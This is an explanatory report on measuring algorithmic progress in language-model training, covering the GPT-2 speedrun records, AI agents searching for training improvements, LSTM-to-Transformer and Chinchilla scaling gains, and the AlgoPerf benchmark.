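Entrants use a machine with eight NVIDIA H100 processors to train a model on FineWeb, a collection of web text, until its validation loss is 3.28 or lower. The rules from late 2024, reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *RWKV-7*, limit the model to 124 million active parameters per token and forbid changes to the data, apart from the batch size. Entrants may change anything else, including the architecture, the optimizer and the software. The contest started from GPT-2 training code by OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy.

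| Date | Training time | Total speedup | Examples of changes since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 45 minutes | 1x | Starting code |
| June 2024 | 31.4 minutes | 1.4x | Newer architecture, tuned learning rate |
| Early October 2024 | 24.9 minutes | 1.8x | Muon |
| Mid-October 2024 | 12.0 minutes | 3.8x | More architecture changes, newer software |
| November 2024 | 7.2 minutes | 6.2x | Extra connections between layers, doubled learning rate |
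| January 2025 | About 3 minutes | 15x | Faster attention software |
| March 2026 | 1.43 minutes | 31x | Lookup table for pairs of tokens |
| May 2026 | 81.2 seconds | 33x | Adjustable correction to attention |
| Mid-2026 | 77.5 seconds | 35x | Changes found by an AI system |

According to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, the speedrun record stayed near 3 minutes for the first half of 2025, then fell to 2 minutes and 20 seconds. The last row of the table comes from BestHub's *Recursive AI's First Results*, which gives 79.7 seconds as the best human time and 77.5 seconds for a system built by the company Recursive.

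METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, classified the 77 records set by March 2026. Techniques that entrants took directly from papers or software libraries sped up training by 6.7x, techniques they adapted by 3.0x, and techniques they invented by 1.6x. These factors multiply to roughly the total speedup of 31x. Muon, which began in this contest, accounts for about 1.26x of the 1.6x. Most of the speedup came from fairly simple changes. Those that METR rated as shallow or moderate together gave a 21x speedup, and deeper ideas gave the remaining factor of about 1.5x.

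### Gundlach's estimate of yearly progress

In a 2026 analysis of the contest, Hans Gundlach, who led the study *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, estimated that the compute needed to train a model of this kind, with fixed size and data, has fallen by about 1.6x per year. METR notes that a separate analysis by Parker Whitfill found a similar rate.

This rate spreads a gain of about 30x over the seven years since GPT-2, although entrants set all the records in the last two years. The longer period makes sense because the starting code was close to the 2019 recipe, so many records only caught up with improvements other researchers had already made. Spreading the same gain over the contest's duration would give more than 6x per year, but that figure would largely measure how fast people can apply known methods.

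Gundlach also asked two AI systems to estimate the FLOPs used for each record, and found that almost all of the time saved came from doing less calculation. Faster software and better use of the hardware contributed only about 1.1x overall. Yet spreading Muon's extra work over the eight processors cut the time from 15.2 to 13.1 minutes, and a software upgrade cut it to 12.0, a combined speedup of nearly 1.3x. If the FLOP estimates are right, other changes must have offset part of this gain by making each operation slower on average.

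The 1.6x rate nearly matches the 1.58x that Gundlach and his coauthors had estimated for training runs of about 10^18 FLOPs between 2012 and 2023, a match he calls suspiciously close. The estimates agree less well for 2019 to 2023, the period that both cover. The earlier experiments imply a total gain of 2.85x over those years, while the contest's rate implies 6.77x. He suspects that some contest tricks don't work on larger models and that entrants have optimized too closely for the benchmark, but also that the earlier study missed some real improvements.

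The comparison across sizes is more encouraging. Judging by loss curves, the gains look similar at 124 million and 1.5 billion parameters, though slightly larger for the small model. Keller Jordan, who runs the contest, did the 1.5-billion-parameter test in October 2024 by enlarging the latest recipe. According to Ecosyste.ms, his model matched the larger GPT-2's accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings for short passages, for $233 instead of $576. That is a 2.5x gain, while at 124 million parameters the mid-October recipe was 3.4 to 3.8 times as fast as the starting code. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, since the first depends on benchmark accuracy and the second on loss.

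The October 2024 test covers only a small part of the total speedup, because entrants have since made the small model train about nine times faster. The best evidence for the later changes comes from a second track of the contest, which uses a 350-million-parameter model and a target loss of 2.92. Most of the progress on that track came from scaling up the small track's recipe, and Gundlach found similar gains on both. But the larger model is less than three times the size of the small one, and entrants brought over so many changes at once that he couldn't separate their effects.

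### What a fixed target at a fixed size can reveal

The contest avoids two of the most common problems with reported speedups. Entrants compare their finished runs with the old record's finished run, not with a point partway through it. The baseline is the previous record, whose settings many people have tuned for months. A new record is therefore good evidence of a gain at this size and loss.

A failed attempt is much weaker evidence that a method doesn't work. *modded nanoGPT WR* (djdumpling, 2026) describes how three Yale students set the May 2026 record after dozens of failures. They tried several ways of reshaping the final learning-rate decay, and all gave the same loss or a worse one. The old schedule had been extensively hand-tuned and the new ones hadn't, so the comparison was biased toward the old method, whereas research papers are usually biased toward the new one.

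The short runs also rule out methods that need time to become useful. AdEMAMix, which ranked first on the largest model in the benchmark by Semenov and colleagues, keeps a running average over tens of thousands of steps. A record run now lasts only about 1,450 steps, and the students' attempt to use AdEMAMix failed. Starting with short passages of text and lengthening them in stages made each step faster, but it lost more time than it saved because the software had to recompile the model at every stage. Recompiling takes seconds, which matters in an 80-second run but not in one that lasts weeks.

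The training budget also shrinks with each record, because the model size and the target are fixed. The starting code processed 10 billion tokens, about 4 times the Chinchilla-optimal amount for a model of this size. By November 2024, entrants needed only 1.7 billion, or 0.7 times that amount. Shorter training gives an advantage to methods that learn quickly at first. The speedrun measures each gain at only one budget, so it can't show whether the gain would grow or shrink in a larger run. The rules also exclude better data and a better balance between model size and data.

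Entrants can overfit to the contest by tuning a recipe to just pass the target. The Yale students succeeded with an adjustable correction that removes information about the current token from an attention layer's output, where it is redundant. The correction let them cut 30 steps from a 1,440-step schedule and saved 0.55 seconds on their development machine, or 0.7% of the training time. In their tests, removing the same 30 steps from the old recipe raised the average loss by 0.0038. The loss varied between identical runs with a standard deviation of about 0.0015, which is roughly the effect of removing 12 steps. They needed ten runs per recipe to establish the gain.

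Careful statistics can rule out luck in a particular comparison, but they don't remove the effect of choosing thousands of details for one model, one dataset and one target. Jordan agrees that some methods in the contest "are unlikely to scale", but points out that nobody can prove a method works at every size.

### Tricks that work at one scale

Gundlach distinguishes gains that rise or fall steadily with compute from what his colleague Zachary Brown calls scale-specific effects. These are tricks that help only near one scale, such as a particular learning-rate adjustment. Fitting a trend to such effects makes little sense, because the best setting for a small model may be wrong for a large one.

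One example is the batch size in nanochat, Karpathy's project for training small chat models. The project has a speed contest to train a model that matches the 1.6-billion-parameter GPT-2 on CORE, a combined score from 22 tests. According to nanochat's *Leaderboard*, Karpathy had tuned a batch size of about 0.5 million tokens on a 12-layer model. A 26-layer model worked better with 1 million, and the larger batch helped cut the record from 2.91 to 2.76 hours. He then replaced the fixed number with a rule that calculates the batch size from the model's depth. Like the rescaling rules for Muon's learning rate and weight decay, this rule could carry over to other model sizes.

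Tuning can also matter less in larger models. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained language models with randomly chosen hyperparameters. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of the settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss. At 134 million parameters and with more training data, 28.1% did. Settings that greatly improve a very small model may therefore bring little benefit to a larger one, where many other choices work nearly as well.

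But 0.1 bits per character is a wide margin. At about four characters per token, that is nearly 0.3 nats of loss per token, more than four times Muon's largest lead over AdamW in the tests by Wen and colleagues. Many of the settings that Lourie and colleagues count as close to the best would still make a comparison between optimizers unreliable.

Their results suggest that small experiments can still be useful if the models are tuned enough. They needed to try at least 64 settings per size to recover a recognizable scaling law from models of 4 to 34 million parameters, and 256 to recover an accurate one. With 4 settings, no law was visible. A team that tunes its small models too little could mistake noise from bad settings for evidence that a method fails to scale.

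### Changes that AI agents found on small models

AI agents can now run this kind of search by themselves. In March 2026, Karpathy released autoresearch, a system in which an agent edits a training program, runs a short experiment and keeps the change if the validation loss falls. *The Karpathy Loop* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the agent ran about 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements. The agent experimented on a 12-layer nanochat model, and Karpathy then applied the changes to a 24-layer one. The larger model has about 730 million parameters outside its embedding layer, judging by the number of tokens it trained on, and the smaller one has roughly 100 million.

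The changes cut the time to match GPT-2 from 2.02 to 1.80 hours, a gain of 1.12x. The new recipe trained on 8% fewer tokens, and the rest of the saving came from processing each token faster. In nanochat's results, the recipe averaged a CORE score of 0.269 over five runs, well above the required 0.257, and its validation loss was slightly lower than the previous record's, so the gain is unlikely to come from a lucky score.

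This does test transfer, but only to a limited extent. VentureBeat reports that the roughly 20 changes "transferred perfectly", but the 1.12x gain measures only their combined effect. A few could have been useless or even harmful on the larger model while others made up for them. It's also unclear whether the gain was smaller on the larger model than on the small one. In a separate overnight run, 126 experiments lowered a small model's loss from 0.9979 to 0.9697 bits per byte, but a lower loss after a fixed time can't be compared directly with a shorter time to a fixed score.

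A second round of autoresearch tested ideas from the speedrun itself. Karpathy said that he had told the agent to look at the contest for inspiration, and that the time to match GPT-2 fell from 1.80 to 1.65 hours (achierius and karpathy, 2026). The useful changes included two pieces of architecture as well as tuned settings. People had already taken many of nanochat's improvements from the speedrun, according to a note by Karpathy quoted in Willison (2026). So at least some gains found at 124 million parameters still help at several times that size. However, the ideas nanochat adopted are a favourable selection, because Karpathy accepts only changes that should work at other depths.

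Transfer was less successful in an experiment on image models. In Safdar and Saadeldin's *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026), an agent ran about a hundred experiments over ten weeks, changing one thing in each. A single early change produced about 80% of the improvement in accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small images. The researchers report "cross-scale anti-transfer", meaning that the agent's small-scale decisions carried over poorly to larger scales. They also switched to harder images when they enlarged the model, so size may not be the only cause. They suggest that agents should recheck earlier decisions whenever the scale or the task changes. Otherwise, an agent that builds on every successful change will carry outdated choices into the larger model.

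Much larger agent searches have not included a transfer test. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes about 10,000 runs on the contest's optimizer track, which counts training steps instead of time and is the source of the Hyperball step counts. The best agent reached the target in 2,930 steps, compared with 2,990 for the human record at the time. The agents didn't always retune the learning rate before testing a new optimizer, and one sometimes stopped runs before the learning rate had finished decaying. Their rejected ideas are therefore as hard to interpret as those of human researchers who had too little time for tuning.

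In August 2026, Prime Intellect repeated the experiment with 18 AI models and 153 agent runs, described in *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*. The best agent cut the number of steps from 3,290 to 2,726, while the human record had fallen to 2,600. The strongest agents kept retesting old decisions. One removed two components that had produced the previous record, because a later change had made them useless. A gain that can disappear when another part of the same 124-million-parameter recipe changes could also disappear when the model grows. Prime Intellect doesn't express much confidence that methods from the contest will scale.

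## Gains that grow with compute: Transformers and the Chinchilla rule

Switching from an older type of network, the LSTM, to the Transformer seems to save more compute as budgets grow. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues measured a gain of 7.9x at one loss and 29x at a lower one. They also calculated that gains from the Chinchilla rule, which replaced an earlier rule for dividing compute between model size and data, grow with compute. When they extrapolated to 2023 budgets, these two changes made up 88% of the total gain on a logarithmic scale. The gap between LSTMs and Transformers widened in their experiments, but their estimate of its size at large budgets depends on exponents measured on very small models.

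### How LSTMs and Transformers use earlier text

An LSTM (long short-term memory network) reads text one token at a time and stores what it has read in a memory of fixed size. At token t, it updates each entry c of the memory by the rule

c_t = f_t·c_(t−1) + i_t·u_t

where u_t is new information, and f_t and i_t are numbers between 0 and 1 that the network calculates from the current token and its own previous output. When f_t is close to 0, the old entry disappears. Information from 500 tokens ago therefore has to survive 500 updates.

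A Transformer keeps a separate record of every earlier token. Its attention layers compare the current token with all of these records, then combine the records, giving the most relevant ones the most weight. Information from 500 tokens ago therefore arrives in a single step, but doubling the length of a passage quadruples the number of comparisons.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) compared LSTMs and Transformers on passages of 1,024 tokens in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. The LSTMs predicted the early tokens of a passage as well as the Transformers did, but fell behind on later ones.

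### Why different exponents make a gain grow

Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and two versions of the Transformer at eight widths. The modern version uses current standard components, while the old one resembles the original 2017 design. The Transformers had 1.6 to 29 million parameters and the LSTMs up to 11.2 million. For each type, they tuned the learning rate at several sizes and used the trend to set it for the others. They then fitted the formula L = 1.9 + A·C^(−α) to the lowest loss L reached at each amount of compute C. The exponent α was 0.093 for the modern Transformer, 0.089 for the old one and 0.067 for the LSTM.

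An LSTM and a Transformer reach the same loss when A_L·C_L^(−α_L) = A_T·C_T^(−α_T), where L stands for the LSTM and T for the Transformer. Solving for the ratio of compute gives

gain = C_L/C_T = (A_L/A_T)^(1/α_L) · C_T^(α_T/α_L − 1).

The last factor makes the gain grow without limit if the Transformer's exponent is the larger of the two. With exponents of 0.093 and 0.067, the gain is proportional to the Transformer's compute raised to the power 0.39, so it grows about 2.4x for every tenfold increase in that compute.

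The two measured gaps fit this pattern. Lowering the loss from 5.3 to 4.4 takes about 27 times as much compute with the modern Transformer and 98 times as much with the LSTM. The Transformer's gain over the LSTM therefore grows by a factor of about 3.6, from 7.9x to roughly 29x.

The changes that turned the old Transformer into the modern one barely affected the exponent. The choice of optimizer also had little effect on it. Adam had a gain of almost 1.9x over plain gradient descent with momentum, and the gain was about the same at every size tested.

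The researchers also tested components one at a time in a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters. Normalizing the signal before each layer instead of after it gave a gain of almost 1.9x. A newer way of encoding token positions gave about 1.4x. A newer activation function, which transforms the values inside each feed-forward network, gave about 1.2x. Three learning-rate schedules, all with some decay, differed by less than 5%.

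Multiplying these separate gains together with the gain from the LSTM to the old Transformer gives 21.7x, but the measured total was only 7.9x. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that an old component may work worse in a modern model than in the model it came from. Removing one component at a time would then exaggerate what each contributes. Any estimate of progress that multiplies savings from separate papers could be too high for the same reason.

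### From Kaplan's rule to the Chinchilla rule

Kaplan and colleagues concluded that most additional compute should go into larger models. By their rule, the best model size grows as C^0.73 and the amount of data as C^0.27, where C is compute. Ten times as much compute therefore calls for a model about 5.4 times as large but only 1.9 times as much data. Under the Chinchilla rule, model size and data both grow by a factor of about 3.2.

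Gopher has 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues used the same compute to train Chinchilla, a model a quarter of Gopher's size, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU, more than 7 percentage points above Gopher.

Gundlach and colleagues calculated the gain from switching to the Chinchilla rule rather than measuring it. They assumed that the scaling law fitted by Hoffmann and colleagues is correct and used it to predict the loss of a model built by Kaplan's rule. They then calculated how much compute a run would need to reach that loss if it divided the compute optimally between model size and training data. Their formula gives the gains below.

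| Compute with Kaplan's rule (FLOPs) | Tokens per parameter with Kaplan's rule | Gain from the Chinchilla rule |
|---|---|---|
| 10^16 | 560 | 2.6x |
| 10^19 | 23 | 1.0x |
| 10^20 | 8 | 1.2x |
| 1.3 × 10^22 | 0.9 | 3.7x |
| 10^24 | 0.1 | 18x |

As compute grows, the gain first falls and then rises, because Kaplan's rule gives small models too much data and large ones too little. The two rules nearly agree around 10^19 FLOPs. Above about 10^23, most of the reducible loss under Kaplan's rule comes from too little data. That loss shrinks only as C^(−0.076), while the reducible loss of a run that divides compute optimally between model size and data shrinks as C^(−0.154), so the gain grows roughly with the square root of compute. It reaches 18x at 10^24 FLOPs, but a test at 10^19 would have shown almost no benefit.

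These figures overstate what developers saved, because developers didn't follow Kaplan's rule that far. At Gopher's budget, the rule gives about 800 billion parameters and 120 billion tokens, and the formula gives a gain of 14x. Gopher was much smaller and trained on much more data than that, and applying the same scaling law to its actual size and data gives a gain of about 4x.

### What caused Kaplan's error

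Hoffmann and colleagues suspected that the learning-rate schedule used by Kaplan and colleagues had distorted the estimate of the best balance between model size and data. That schedule decayed the learning rate over about 130 billion tokens in every run, so the losses for shorter training came from before the decay had finished. This could have made training on less data look worse than it is.

Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) tested this explanation in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, with more than 900 runs on models of 5 to 901 million parameters. They first reproduced Kaplan's result, then corrected the suspected errors one after another. The table gives the exponent a for two collections of web text, where the best model size grows as C^a and C is training compute. The Chinchilla rule corresponds to a = 0.5.

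| Setup | RefinedWeb | OpenWebText2 |
|---|---|---|
| Kaplan's setup | 0.835 | 0.864 |
| Also counting the last layer's compute | 0.706 | 0.699 |
| Also shortening the warmup | 0.602 | 0.603 |
| Also matching the decay to each run | 0.571 | 0.574 |
| Tuned optimizer settings, no decay | 0.497 | 0.518 |

The last layer, which scores every possible next token, takes up most of the computation in a very small model. Leaving it out of the count reduced the smallest model from 5.2 million parameters to 0.3 million, but the largest by only 8%. Small models therefore appeared to need much less compute than they did.

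The warmup lasted 3,000 steps, or about 1.6 billion tokens, for every model size. For the smallest models, the warmup alone was longer than the optimal training run. They needed extra data just to get past it, which made the need for data appear to grow only slowly with compute.

Kaplan and colleagues had also used the same batch size of about half a million tokens for most runs, so a small model on a small budget took only a few hundred steps. Porian and colleagues chose the batch size and learning rate separately for each model size. For small batches, they also had to make AdamW average squared gradients over more steps, because the usual setting gave poor results.

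The unfinished decay mattered little. Matching the decay to each run moved the exponent only from 0.60 to 0.57, and the researchers reached about 0.50 with a constant learning rate after tuning the other settings. At each budget they tested, runs with the best model size completed less than 1.5% of the decay in Kaplan's schedule. If the lack of decay raises the loss by a similar amount at every size, it does not change which size is best.

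Shortening the warmup and tuning the optimizer each lowered the loss by up to 0.5 on small budgets but hardly at all on large ones. Learning-rate decay also lowered the loss on large budgets, and seemed to make it fall faster as compute grew. An unfinished decay schedule can therefore give the right model size but the wrong exponent for the loss.

Kaplan and colleagues had noticed the batch size problem. Their raw exponent was 0.88, and they adjusted it to 0.73 by estimating what smaller batches would have achieved. Porian and colleagues got 0.72 when they used tuned settings but restored the long warmup and the incomplete compute count. This close match is good evidence that Porian and colleagues had found the main causes, though the size of each correction may depend on the order in which they made the corrections.

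### Extrapolating to 2023

Gundlach and colleagues applied their fitted curves to a budget of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOPs, their estimate of the 2023 frontier based on the trend among notable models, although Gopher had already used more than 40 times as much. At that budget, the total gain over an LSTM is 3,360x. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimates a gain of 22,000x from published results for 2012 to 2023.

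The Transformer and the Chinchilla rule together account for 88% of the 3,360x gain on a logarithmic scale, which is a combined gain of about 1,270x. Everything else multiplies that by only about 2.6, including an assumed 2x for mixture-of-experts models. At this budget, the formula gives 3.7x for the Chinchilla rule, which leaves about 340x for the Transformer.

The 1,270x total already includes the 3.7x. The Transformers in the experiments were already scaled according to the Chinchilla rule, so the researchers calculated how much of the measured gap to attribute to the rule. The full 1,270x therefore depends on the exponents of the LSTM (0.067) and the old Transformer (0.089). With these values, the gain grows about 215-fold from 10^15 FLOPs, roughly where the Transformer reaches a loss of 5.3, to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOPs.

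The constant 2x gain for mixture-of-experts models is probably too low. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites the studies by Krajewski, Tian and their colleagues, which found larger gains that grow with compute. Replacing 2x with the roughly 7x that Tian and colleagues measured near this budget would raise the total to about 12,000x and make an even larger share of it depend on scale.

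### How much the result depends on the exponents

The largest Transformer run used about 2 × 10^17 FLOPs, judging by the model's size and the amount of training data. The points used for the fit start at 10^16 FLOPs and span little more than one order of magnitude, but the extrapolation extends to a budget about 65,000 times that of the largest run.

Over such a long extrapolation, tiny differences in the exponents matter. The old and modern Transformers, with exponents of 0.089 and 0.093, look practically the same in the experiments. But using 0.093 would make the gain over the LSTM grow about 580-fold instead of 215-fold. If the LSTM's exponent were 0.075 instead of 0.067, the gain would grow only about 21-fold. The researchers' sensitivity analysis gives totals from 485x to 35,860x under one set of assumptions and from 17x to 2.16 million under another.

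In the paper's first version, the measured gaps were 6.3x and 26x, and the extrapolated total was 6,930x. In the revised version, both gaps are larger but the total is half as large, because the gain grows slightly more slowly between the two losses.

Other researchers have found exponents close to the Transformer's. Porian and colleagues, for example, report about 0.1. Gundlach and colleagues found very little research on how LSTMs scale, so the LSTM's exponent has no similar check. They cite a study of speech models by Droppo and Elibol, which also found a steeper exponent for Transformers. But a translation study they cite, by Bansal and colleagues, found little difference in how the loss fell with more data when the model was part LSTM.

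### Was the LSTM a fair baseline?

Gundlach and colleagues put the same effort into tuning the learning rate of each type of network. The Transformer's other settings came from years of work on training large models on web text, while the LSTM's came mostly from a 2017 study of small datasets, where overfitting was the main problem.

One of those settings was dropout, which the 2017 recipe used to prevent memorization by randomly switching off parts of the network. Removing it lowered the loss of an LSTM with about 3 million parameters from 6.5 to 5.9. By the LSTM's own scaling law, that improvement is equivalent to about 8x more compute, as much as the whole gap to the modern Transformer at a loss of 5.3. Another overlooked setting could have a similar effect, and if it mattered more in larger models, it would raise the exponent. The researchers acknowledge that extensive tuning at every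 size might make LSTMs scale better.

The LSTM also had a single layer at every size, whereas the Transformers became deeper as they became wider. A layer of width 256 has only about half a million weights (8 × 256²), so most of the parameters in the largest LSTM were in the embedding layer. Widening the LSTM without adding layers may explain some of the difference in exponents. However, one layer did better than two at both the smallest and largest sizes where the researchers compared them. It is unknown whether that would hold for an LSTM a thousand times larger.

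Training propagated errors back through at most 32 tokens in the LSTM, while the Transformer could use all 128 tokens of a passage. That limit may have kept the LSTM from learning connections between more distant tokens. But 128 tokens is a very short passage, and Kaplan and colleagues found that Transformers had their advantage on later tokens, so longer passages could well have widened the gap.

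The learning-rate schedule is another source of uncertainty. The runs lasted for 40 tokens per parameter, about twice the Chinchilla amount, and the researchers fitted their curves to the lowest losses reached during training. Many of those losses were probably recorded while the learning rate was still fairly high. This applies to both types of network, so the effect may partly cancel out, but it would cancel completely only if learning-rate decay helped both equally at every size.

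### Recurrent networks with a modern design

A newer recurrent network casts doubt on the idea that reading text through a fixed-size memory lowers the exponent. In *xLSTM Scaling Laws*, Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025) compared Transformers with xLSTM, a redesigned LSTM that several of them had helped develop. They trained 672 models with 80 million to 7 billion parameters on 2 billion to 2 trillion tokens. xLSTM had a lower loss than the Transformer at every budget from 2.8 × 10^18 to 8.5 × 10^22 FLOPs.

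The proposed explanation is that xLSTM uses less compute to move information between tokens. A developer can therefore train a larger network with the same amount of compute, and the best xLSTM models had more parameters than the best Transformers, with about the same amount of training data. The saving depends on the length of the text. Most runs used passages of 8,192 tokens, a length at which attention takes a considerable share of the Transformer's compute.

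Beck and colleagues' comparison may favour xLSTM, because they trained both networks with a recipe derived from the one for an earlier xLSTM model and used a fairly old Transformer design, that of Llama 2. Even so, if xLSTM's exponent had been as far below the Transformer's as the plain LSTM's was, xLSTM would have fallen far behind over more than four orders of magnitude of compute.

The redesign, xLSTM, borrows a good deal from the Transformer. It alternates its memory layers with feed-forward networks, has many layers, and can process all the tokens of a passage in parallel during training. The gain that Gundlach and colleagues measured therefore comes from the whole change from a plain, single-layer LSTM to a Transformer. Their experiments cannot separate the effect of attention from those of depth, feed-forward layers and better training settings.

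## What the cases share and where they differ

Among the eight cases, some gains disappeared as the budget grew, some stayed the same and some increased. The researchers kept different things equal and measured gains in different units, so the sizes of the gains aren't directly comparable.

| Case | Range of budgets | Held equal | Unit of the gain | Change as the budget grew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
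| Kaddour and colleagues: six methods on BERT and T5 | 6 to 24 hours on one graphics card | Model size, training time | Loss and test scores | Five had no consistent gain, and layer stacking lost its lead on T5 |
| Wen and colleagues: Muon against a tuned AdamW | 130M to 1.2B parameters, 1x to 8x Chinchilla | Model size, loss | Tokens | Fell from 1.4x to 1.1x |
| Qiu and colleagues: Muon with rescaled settings | 190M to 1.4B parameters, 1x Chinchilla | Loss | Compute | Stayed near 1.4x |
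| Tian and colleagues: mixture-of-experts models | 10^18 to 10^22 FLOPs, partly extrapolated | Loss, but not memory | Compute | Rose from 2.9x to 7.2x |
| Goyal and colleagues: a strict filter for CLIP | 32 to 640 million image-caption pairs | Model size, pairs processed | Accuracy | Lead ended near 450 million pairs |
| Busbridge and colleagues: distillation | 20 to 512 billion tokens | Student size, loss | Compute for the student only | Fell from 2.9x to 1.4x |
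| Khatri and colleagues: reinforcement learning | Up to 100,000 GPU-hours | GPU-hours | Pass rate | Some slow recipes overtook faster ones |
| GPT-2 speedrun | One small model, with a few tests on larger ones | Loss, data, machine | Time | Part of the gain carried over to larger models |
| Gundlach and colleagues: LSTM to Transformer | Up to about 2 × 10^17 FLOPs | Loss | Compute | Rose from 7.9x to 29x |
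| Gundlach and colleagues: Chinchilla rule | 10^19 to 10^24 FLOPs, calculated | Loss | Compute | Rose from 1.0x to 18x |

Where a gain really ran out, the researchers had usually increased compute while keeping another resource fixed. That resource was network size for layer stacking, the data pool for the CLIP filter, and student size for distillation. The gains that grew came from comparisons in which model size and data could both increase. Muon doesn't fit this pattern. Two studies of it increased model size and data together, but its gain fell in one and held in the other.

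### Why a gain can seem to vanish

A reported gain can shrink or disappear in later tests for six main reasons, and a different observation identifies each one.

| Cause | Observation that identifies it |
|---|---|
| Half-decayed baseline | At the original budget, a baseline run with a finished learning-rate decay closes the gap |
| Undertuned baseline | At the original budget, better settings for the baseline close the gap, even though its decay was already finished |
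| Settings unsuited to larger models | At the larger size, retuning the new method restores its gain |
| Fixed training length | Training the larger models on more data restores the gain, but retuning doesn't |
| Shrinking loss gap read as a shrinking speedup | Converting each gap into a compute-equivalent gain gives about the same number at every budget |
| Real exhaustion | The gain still falls after all these checks, and enlarging one particular resource delays its end |

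If the baseline is half-decayed or undertuned, some or all of the reported gain never existed, and the error can be found without a larger budget. An outdated baseline also inflates the gain. Chen and colleagues report that their grown model with 7.4 billion parameters matched a 13-billion-parameter version of GPT-3, from 2020, with about one-twentieth of the compute. Their estimated gain over a current standard Transformer at the same budget is only 1.8x.

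Showing that a gain has really run out takes separate evidence, because a researcher can always suspect that one more setting was badly chosen. The best evidence is a crossover that moves when the scarce resource grows, as Mohri and colleagues found when they enlarged their samples of web text. Another sign is an absolute saving that stops growing, as the saving from layer stacking nearly did in very long runs.

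A single result can also have several causes. Muon's reported gain fell from 2x to 1.4x mostly because of better AdamW tuning, and the further fall to 1.1x may be partly due to poor settings for Muon on the largest model.

The same faults can hide a gain that grows. If a baseline is badly tuned on small models but not on large ones, a true gain that rises from 1.2x to 1.5x could look like a steady 1.5x. A speedup can also increase while the loss gap stays constant, and a fixed training length probably hid the growing advantage of mixture-of-experts models. Chen and colleagues suggest that earlier studies of model growth missed the rising gain because they did not both tune each architecture separately and scale model size and data together.

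### Larger models and longer training

More compute can make a method look better or worse, depending on whether the compute goes into model size or data. In the tests by Wen and colleagues, the speedup from matrix-based optimizers generally rose with more data but fell with larger models, whereas layer stacking kept its gain in larger models and lost it in longer runs.

A formula from *Towards Robust Scaling Laws for Optimizers* (2026) helps explain how this can happen. It uses one scaling law for all optimizers and gives each optimizer two efficiency factors:

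L = E + A/(ρ_N·N)^α + B/(ρ_D·D)^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. An optimizer with ρ_N = 1.5 and ρ_D = 1 makes every model perform like a baseline model 1.5 times as large. If developers split compute optimally between model size and data, the optimizer's gain is 1.5x at every budget.

This constant gain varies with model size and training data when researchers measure it in tokens, as how much more data the baseline needs at the same model size. With the constants Hoffmann and colleagues fitted, the gain is 1.43x for a model with 130 million parameters at 1x Chinchilla. Training the same model on eight times as much data raises the gain to 1.96x. Increasing the model to 1.2 billion parameters without adding data lowers it from 1.43x to 1.18x, and adding data in proportion brings it back up to 1.37x.

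An optimizer's gain in compute can seem to grow with longer training and shrink with larger models even when it is constant. This could explain why the gains of SOAP and Kron rose with more data. It explains little of Muon's decline at 1x Chinchilla, where the measured gain fell from 1.4x to 1.2x.

### AlgoPerf as a testing standard

AlgoPerf is the most fully developed standard for comparing training algorithms. Dahl and colleagues chose fixed targets because training curves often cross. In one example, two runs of the same image classifier swapped the lead several times, even when each was judged by its best result so far.

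The targets come from four standard optimizers, each tried with 200 combinations of settings on every task. The target for each task is the median result of 20 runs with the best combination. These runs got only three quarters of the time later allowed to entrants. An entrant therefore has to match a carefully tuned standard method.

AlgoPerf entrants can change how the parameters update, which data goes into each batch and how large the batches are, but they can't change the model or speed up the basic software. The GPT-2 speedrun is less strict. *Aster* (2026) describes an AI system that cut the speedrun record from 96.8 to 95.2 seconds by improving low-level GPU code, which AlgoPerf would not allow.

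The benchmark treats the tuning method as part of the algorithm. In early tests, NAdamW, a variant of AdamW with a different form of momentum, scored 0.85 with one set of search ranges and 0.60 with another. AdamW scored between 0.60 and 0.73, so the choice of ranges could have put either optimizer ahead. AlgoPerf has two tracks to deal with this:

- **External tuning:** Entrants specify ranges or a short list of settings that must serve all workloads. In the first competition, the organizers tried five combinations per workload, kept the fastest, repeated this five times and used the median.
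- **Self-tuning:** The algorithm gets no outside help. It uses the same settings everywhere or adjusts them during the timed run.

The final score rewards algorithms that reach many targets in a time close to that of the fastest entry.

*Accelerating Neural Network Training* (Kasimbeg, Schneider et al., 2025) reports the results of the first competition, which had 18 entries and eight main workloads. Distributed Shampoo, a version of the optimizer on which SOAP is based, won the external track. It took about 28% less time than the baseline on average, a gain of roughly 1.4x. The gain ranged from about 1.05x on one of the two speech recognition workloads to 2.3x on predicting the properties of molecules. Neither Distributed Shampoo nor the baseline reliably reached the target on one image classifier. The average is only approximate because it counts a missed target as reached at the time limit.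 Schedule-Free AdamW, which averages parameters instead of decaying the learning rate, won the self-tuning track with about 8% less time than that track's baseline.

Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms*, added a language model, bringing the number of workloads to nine, and tested 13 self-tuning entries. Schedule-Free AdamW won again, although it reached only six of the nine targets. The second-placed entry was nominally AdEMAMix, but its slow average was set to phase in over 500,000 steps and the runs lasted at most about 113,000, so it was practically a well-tuned AdamW. A version that did use the slow average came twelfth overall, but on the language model it reached the target in 27% of the allowed time, compared with 38% for the baseline. A developer of language models who looked only at the overall ranking could therefore miss a 1.4x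 speedup on the task that matters most to them.

Whether Muon looked better than NAdamW also depended on the tuning rules. Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues tried 100 combinations of settings for each optimizer and scored them by speed, extrapolating some unfinished runs. With one combination for all nine workloads, Muon scored 0.93 and NAdamW 0.99. With the best combination for each workload, Muon scored 1.97 and NAdamW 1.51.

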